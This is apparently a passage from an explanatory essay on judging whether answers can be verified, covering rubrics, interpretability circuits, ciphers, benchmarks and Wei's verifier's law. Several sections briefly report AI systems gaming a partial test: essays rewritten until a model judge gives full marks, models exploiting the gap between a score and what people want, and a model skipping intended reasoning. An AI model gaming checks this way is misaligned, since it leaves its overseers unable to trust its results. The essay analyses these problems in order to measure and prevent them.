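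A scoring rubric divides the judgement into separate items. A rubric for an essay on the causes of a war might give one mark for naming three causes, one for dating each of them and one for answering an objection. Two markers are more likely to agree on these items than on whether the essay is good. But each item tests only part of an essay's quality. An essay with three wrong dates could get the mark for dating if the marker checks only that the dates are there, and an excellent essay arguing that a single cause explains the war would lose the mark for naming three.

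A rubric is also easier to satisfy if the writer knows what is on it. A program that rewrites an essay until a model judge gives it full marks is making repeated attempts against a partial test, so it can accumulate false fits like the solver with 20 hard tasks. One precaution is to hide some rubric items from the writer and use them only to grade the final draft. Another is to have experts read the whole answer. OpenAI does this for GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, but says it takes a lot of resources.

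### Several explanations of one neural network

Explanations have the same problem when more than one fits the evidence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simpler procedure inside a neural network that explains how it produces its answers. They usually look for one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one would pass the field's standard tests.

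Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

Next they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. An interpretation passed if each gate's value always matched the activity of its neuron. They found 45,543 passing interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

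They also tried the opposite approach, starting with a procedure and looking for it in the network. XOR can be broken down in various ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers counted 56 such formulas and tested two of them by hand. They changed an intermediate value in the formula, made the corresponding change inside the network, and compared the outputs. Both formulas passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to neurons.

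XOR has only four input combinations, so if circuits gave random outputs, one in 16 would match it on all four. Real circuits aren't random, but four outputs can't rule out many of them. A network trained on several tasks at once has to satisfy more conditions. Méloux and colleagues found that fewer explanations passed as the number of logic gates a network had to learn rose from one to four, with no clear change beyond four.

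Larger networks had many more passing explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 by the first approach and eight by the second. With five neurons, the medians were about 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one passing explanation by the first approach, and under 2% did by the second.

These totals partly reflect a strict way of counting. The researchers treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different procedures, or if they place the same procedure in different neurons. Two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection therefore count as separate explanations. But strict counting can't explain why two different formulas both passed.

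A stronger objection is that these were toy networks. Large language models have a different design and learn from far more varied data, which might rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think anyone who relies on it should show why the problem would disappear. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This doesn't prove the whole network has as many, because they couldn't search the earlier layers for circuits that connect to these.

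Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. The researchers also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

Others may reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. After Makelov and colleagues warned that a common method of explaining neural networks could activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, Wu and colleagues similarly replied in 2024 that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control what the network does.

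Whether this reply is adequate depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who only wants to change a particular output can use any explanation that predicts the effect of the change, and can check it by making the change. Predicting how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs requires more, because explanations that agree on familiar inputs can differ on new ones. For example, "take the last number" and "take the largest number" give the same result on every rising list, so only a list in some other order can show which rule a program follows.

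## How to judge in advance whether a result can be checked

People usually ask whether to trust a result after they have it, when a plausible answer is already in front of them. It is easier to be fair beforehand, and a rough estimate at that stage may show that the work needs a better test. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down what would count as a right answer.
2. Decide whether the test is exact or partial. If it is exact, whatever passes is right, and the other steps are unnecessary.
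3. Estimate the number of candidates, including those the solver will try and discard.
4. Estimate the chance that a wrong candidate would pass the test.
5. Fix the tolerance, by listing the exceptions and corrections the solver may make and counting the ways to make them.
6. Multiply the figures from steps 3, 4 and 5 to get the expected number of false fits.

Suppose a family historian wants an AI system to search 200,000 baptism records for an ancestor named Mary Kelly. The right answer is that woman's own record. Matching details are only evidence that a record is hers, so checking them is a partial test.

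| Detail that must also match | Wrong records that match it | Expected false fits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 in 500 | 400 |
| Year of birth | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| Father's first name | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Mother's maiden name | 1 in 200 | 0.01 |

If the historian knows only the name and the year, the search will find about 20 wrong women, and a better AI system won't help. Looking for the mother's maiden name first would be more useful.

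Accepting looser matches also lowers confidence in the result. Allowing the year to be off by up to two in either direction multiplies the expected number of false fits (m) by five, and accepting three spellings of the maiden name multiplies it by three, which raises it from 0.01 to 0.15. If the chance that the right record survives (p) is 80%, the formula p / (p + m) gives 84% confidence in a match, compared with 99% without these allowances.

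Multiplying is also valid only if the details are unrelated, and here they aren't. Parents often gave a later child the name of one who had died, so the calculation greatly underestimates the chance of a second Mary Kelly with the same parents. Sudoku rectangles and matching jigsaw pieces cause the same problem. When the expected number of false fits is very small, the main danger is usually a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one, which is worth looking for separately.

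The solver should fix the tolerance before seeing the data, because almost any exception seems reasonable once it makes a good answer fit. In *Question about unicity distance*, kckluge (2025) suggested using Shannon's measure to formalise the complaint that proposed readings of the Voynich manuscript have "too many degrees of freedom", and asked how to apply it to Brumbaugh's reading. In Brumbaugh's system, each sign stands for a digit from 1 to 9, and each digit stands for about three letters, so 7 can be G, P or Y. One six-sign label becomes 757752, which he read as PEPPER.

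As a rough estimate, if the script has 20 common signs, choosing a digit for each takes about 63 bits. Choosing among three letters each time uses 1.6 of the 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so the unicity distance is about 39 letters. A six-letter label is therefore too short to confirm the system. One sign in this label stands for 7 in one place and 2 in another, which kckluge attributes to variant shapes that the transcription groups together. If the reader could choose between two digits for every sign, the unicity distance would rise to about 100 letters.

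### Four tasks compared

The figures for false fits in this table are all estimates.

| Task | Candidates | Test | Expected false fits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-letter cryptogram in simple substitution, with up to three corrections | 3 × 10^35 combinations of key and corrections | The whole text reads as English (partial) | About one in a billion | Self-certifying |
| 13-letter cryptogram in simple substitution, with no corrections | 4 × 10^26 keys | The text reads as English (partial) | Between 1 and 3,500 readings | Needs outside evidence |
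| Bug fix with ten tests | No practical limit | All ten tests pass (partial) | 0.1 to 0.3 for each wrong fix tried | Needs review and better tests |
| Policy memo | No practical limit | Readers find it convincing (partial) | Many, but nobody can count them | Check its parts separately |

The first row uses Shannon's redundancy figure of 2.3 bits per letter, which is more cautious than Hellman's 3.2. With Hellman's figure, the expected number of false fits would be about 10^-26.

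The second row assumes the same pattern of repeated letters as the Zodiac killer's 13-symbol cipher. About one string in 700,000 has this pattern. There are about 740,000 meaningful 13-letter strings if English has 1.5 bits of entropy per letter, but 2.5 billion if it has 2.4 bits. The higher entropy is more realistic for such a short text, so the solver should expect thousands of rival readings.

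If each of the ten tests for the bug fix independently caught half of all wrong fixes, one in 1,024 wrong fixes would pass them all. If all ten tests checked the same behaviour, half would pass. The table's range comes from *SWEPatchTest*, where 11% to 26% of wrong patches passed the tests that AI systems wrote. The range may not apply to another project, so a programmer who needs a reliable figure has to measure it on that project.

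Some claims in a memo are easier to check than others. A reader can look up the memo's sources and repeat its calculations, but can't find out whether the recommended policy would work better than the alternatives. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the similar example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a moment, but it would take years to establish whether it is good for people in general.

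### Measuring how often wrong answers pass

One way to measure the chance of a false fit is to give the solver input that has no answer. A codebreaker can shuffle the symbols of a ciphertext and run the same program on it many times. If the program often reports a readable solution, its solution to the real cipher is weak evidence. This check detects methods that can find an answer in anything. McKay's search of *Moby Dick* exposed this flaw in the Bible Code.

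Testing a method on shuffled data is less good at detecting wrong answers that depend on features of the real data. For example, repeated phrases in a text can create rival readings, but shuffling removes those phrases. The number of trials also limits what the test can establish. If 100 shuffled texts produce no false fits, the true rate of false fits could still be as high as 3%.

A milder version keeps the real material but removes the right answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the options from groups of five multiple-choice questions about the same passage into one list of 20. They deleted the right answers to two of the five questions and told the models they could answer "none". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an option for 17% of the questions whose right answer was missing. Seven of the eight open-weight models did so for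 87% to nearly 100% of them.

A model's accuracy on the other questions would not have predicted how often it answered the impossible ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both right about 75% of the time, but the first answered 28% of the impossible questions and the second answered 70%. The results also depended on the wording. When each question had its own short list of options that included "none of these", every model gave fewer false answers, but ten of the 11 also rejected more right ones. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the rates could differ in ordinary use. Anyone running this check should use the same instructions and settings as for the real task.

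Planting known answers can measure both kinds of error. The person running the check mixes solved problems with unsolved ones, without saying which are which, then counts how many wrong answers to the solved problems the test accepts and how many right ones it rejects. The Playfair challenges were similar, because Schmeh knew every message. For the bug fix, a programmer could put 40 deliberate faults into a working version of the code, one at a time. If six of the faulty versions pass all ten tests, the tests miss about 15% of such faults. An organisation could test its memo reviewers by changing a figure in some of the memos.

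This check is limited because planted problems may be easier than the real ones, or different in kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. It includes "warm-up" versions with known solutions, which help test both the models and the checking programs. In early trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups but showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and gave up. Planted faults are similarly limited to those that somebody thought of.

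A third method is to hold back part of the data until the solver has committed to an answer. A codebreaker might work on the first 40 letters of the 64-letter cryptogram and then apply the key to the other 24. Those 24 letters have about 77 bits of redundancy, and the solver can't have adjusted the key to suit them. Holding them back helps when the solver may have made choices that nobody counted. If the solver followed a fixed rule, it adds no evidence, because Shannon's formula already includes every letter.

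Epoch AI uses this approach for problems that ask for a construction that works for every positive integer. No program can check every integer, so the model has to submit a general procedure. The checking program runs it on large integers for which nobody knows a construction and a brute-force search would take too long. A procedure that only reproduces published examples will fail. As with the tests of Claude's rule for odd numbers, passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the procedure works for every integer.

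Held-back data also can't reveal a fault that affects all the data, such as a transcription error repeated throughout a manuscript. And the same held-back data can be used as a test only once, because a solver who sees the result, changes the method and tries again has started to fit the method to that data.

### The blind test of cuneiform

Several solvers can also work on the same problem without seeing each other's answers. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London used this method to test whether anyone could read Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylon. Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World’s Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved* explains why people doubted that anyone could. The decipherers, Edward Hincks and Henry Rawlinson, said that many signs had six or more possible readings. A critic calculated that the eight signs Hincks read as "Nebuchadnezzar"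 could be read in 393,216 ways.

William Henry Fox Talbot, an inventor of photography, proposed that he and Rawlinson translate the same inscription separately. If the versions agreed, he wrote, "it must indicate that they have Truth for their basis". Hincks and Julius Oppert joined them. The inscription was an 800-line account of the reign of King Tiglath-Pileser I. Each man had to send his translation in a sealed packet. The six judges didn't claim expertise in the language and didn't need it, because their job was to compare four English texts.

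According to Hebrew Union College's *Race to the Bottom*, only Rawlinson and Talbot finished all 54 sections. Hincks received his copy late and had just 18 days. The translations differed in places, but University of Hamburg (2015) reports that they largely agreed. Torres Torres writes that the society officially accepted the decipherment on 29 May 1857.

If two translators had picked readings to suit themselves, they would have agreed on a name like Nebuchadnezzar about once in 393,216 attempts. The agreement is therefore strong evidence that the method gave definite readings. It is weaker evidence that those readings were right, because the four translators could draw on results that Hincks and Rawlinson had been publishing and disputing for years. A wrong value that all four had accepted would have appeared in every translation. The sign values did have separate support, though, from inscriptions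 in several languages, where Hincks had matched the names of Persian kings.

When solvers work without seeing each other's answers, comparing their results can reveal what one of them invented, but not a mistake they all made. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when one AI model makes repeated attempts. Even different models and people should not all start from the same translation or list of hints, since they could all repeat its errors.

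### How easily a solver could guess the answer

The guess rate is easiest to control when someone is designing the problem. Glazer and colleagues did so in 2024 with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check without reading a proof. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a contributor recalls that every answer had to be a single exact number with at least about 20 digits. There are 9 × 10^19 numbers with 20 digits, so a random guess has practically no chance of being right. The benchmark also accepts other exact answers, such as algebraic expressions.

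But solvers can make informed guesses. For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 of the reasoning records that OpenAI's o3-mini-high produced on these problems, 13 of which led to correct answers. In a substantial minority of those 13, the model skipped some of the intended reasoning. In one, it formed a correct conjecture from informal evidence and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove the conjecture.

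The long answer is still good evidence that the conjecture was right in that case, since a wrong formula would be unlikely to produce the same 20 digits. But it isn't evidence that the model could have proved the conjecture. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls large answers and other safeguards against guessing "only partial defenses", because they don't establish that the model was right for the right reasons. This may not matter to someone who only needs the number, but someone who wants to know whether the model can do research would need to see the proof.

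Multiple-choice questions have a much higher guess rate, 25% with four options, and partial knowledge raises it further. A model can sometimes choose the right answer without even seeing the question. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it worked out that the missing question was probably about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that models can do surprisingly well from the options alone, and argues that this isn't always a shallow trick, since working out a missing question takes some skill.

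Asking the same question repeatedly protects only against random guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a solver choosing at random among five options has about one chance in ten million of answering correctly ten times in a row. But a model that always chooses the odd one out will give the same answer every time, so ten correct answers may be no better evidence than one.

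Combining the options from several questions into one list, as Eltahir and colleagues did, makes guessing harder without anyone having to write new questions. The chance of randomly getting five four-option questions right falls from one in 1,024 to one in about 1.9 million. Every model's accuracy also fell. On the questions about passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 95.5% to 92.3%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 70% to 47%. To test whether the longer list caused the drop, the researchers replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions. All the text models then did at least as well as on the original format. The weaker models had apparently gained more than the stronger ones from ruling out a few poor options in that format.

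Making an answer hard to guess doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it followed with a revised version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

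If the answer key for a problem with a 20-digit answer is wrong, a solver who does everything correctly will be marked wrong. A solver who matches the key has probably made the same mistake as its writer or seen the key beforehand. The length of the answer can also help expose the error, because separate solvers are unlikely to agree on 20 digits by chance. If several of them give the same number and the key has a different one, the problem's author should check the key.

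### Wei's claim about tasks that are easy to check

An easy test is useful for training AI systems as well as for judging their work. In 2025 Jason Wei proposed what he called the verifier's law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. According to this law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His reason is that a model in reinforcement learning makes many attempts and adjusts to the scores they receive, so anyone who can score the attempts cheaply can train it. He lists five conditions:

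- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The score closely matches the quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions by how good they are, and doesn't just pass or fail them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps improving the best ones. One problem it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, meets all five conditions. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

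The number of false fits affects the fourth condition. A program can instantly score millions of readings of a 13-letter cryptogram by how closely they resemble English, but the score won't show which one the sender wrote. A model trained on that score would get better at finding false fits. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that this problem grows with training, because the model learns to exploit the difference between the test and what people want.

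Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. We therefore can't use the popular benchmarks to measure how much worse AI does on tasks that are hard to check, because they include so few such tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly says that measurements of how long a task AI can complete include too few tasks with unclear goals or results.

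Modern ciphers are a counterexample to the short version of the law. Given a message and its encrypted form, a computer can check a proposed 128-bit key almost instantly, and one correct key certainly exists. Nobody expects a model to learn to find such keys, because a key with one wrong bit gives a result as meaningless as any other wrong key does. This task meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, which is a score that shows when the solver is getting closer. The longer version of the law holds here only because it includes that condition, which many important problems also fail to meet.

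Unsolved mathematics is a fairer test of Wei's claim, because nobody can train a model on the answers. One of Epoch AI's open problems is to find a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, described by a group called M23. A computer can quickly check a proposed polynomial, but no known method can find one. Epoch also has a separate collection of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with solutions checked in Lean. By 29 October 2026, 17 of them had been solved. That is some evidence for Wei's claim, although Epoch counts solutions whether or not AI was involved.

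Wei also recommends making tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates problems that a solver can check directly from those that need privileged information to check, such as the known answers to competition questions. An answer key can help train a model to solve competition problems, but a user who gives the model a new problem has no key. The model may be very good at such problems and still produce an answer that the user can't verify.

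Somebody also has to choose the test cases. Keles, whose work Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for any real system. Wei's first condition, that people agree on what a good solution is, may therefore fail even when the tests run automatically.

Tasks can also be hard to check for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* criticizes the usual division into easy and hard to verify because the second category groups together different kinds of tasks. A reader's response to it predicts that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the others. This seems plausible, because money can pay for a long experiment or an expert's time, but not for the additional letters needed to check a solution to a 13-letter cipher.

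### What a preference for checkable problems leaves out

Jaff's instruction to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers was sensible for a demonstration, since he could choose any cipher. A historian who wants to know what a particular short letter says can't switch to a different one. If researchers and companies mostly choose problems with reliable tests, they may neglect more important ones.

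Epoch AI would have preferred a random sample of unsolved mathematics for its collection of open problems, but it needed problems whose solutions a program could check. In Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, the mathematician Daniel Litt writes that the collection "will miss vast swathes of mathematical activity". His colleague Dan Romik gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. The hypothesis says where a certain function can equal zero, and a program could check a single exception, so disproving it would qualify for the collection but proving it would not.

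In many other problems too, a program can check that an object has certain properties but usually can't check that no such object exists. A security researcher can show that software has a flaw by exploiting it, but to show that it has none, the researcher must consider every possible attack. If people asked AI systems only to find such things, they would get many counterexamples and bug reports but few general theories or assurances of safety.

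People also give AI systems work that nobody will check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by giving each task two costs, one for having AI do it and one for having a person verify the result. As AI gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating, but people's capacity to verify them doesn't grow as fast. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check. According to MIT Sloan, AI can write more code than anyone can realistically review, and companies often release it anyway.

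It is sometimes better to change the question so that part of it has a good test. Epoch's hardest topological problem is to find a procedure that decides whether changing a single crossing is enough to untie a given knot, and Epoch's program can run any proposed procedure on examples. Litt says that putting open questions into a checkable form involves interesting mathematics of its own. The new question may, however, be easier than the old one. Epoch warns that a program may accept a solution that lacks the wider insight the problem's author had in mind, and Litt expects people will still have to review the solutions.

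The policy memo could change in the same way. Its writer could be asked to predict how the policy will affect a published statistic within a year, and to say what result would count against the recommendation. Readers could check the prediction after the year, but they would still have to decide whether the statistic was a good measure of the policy's goal.
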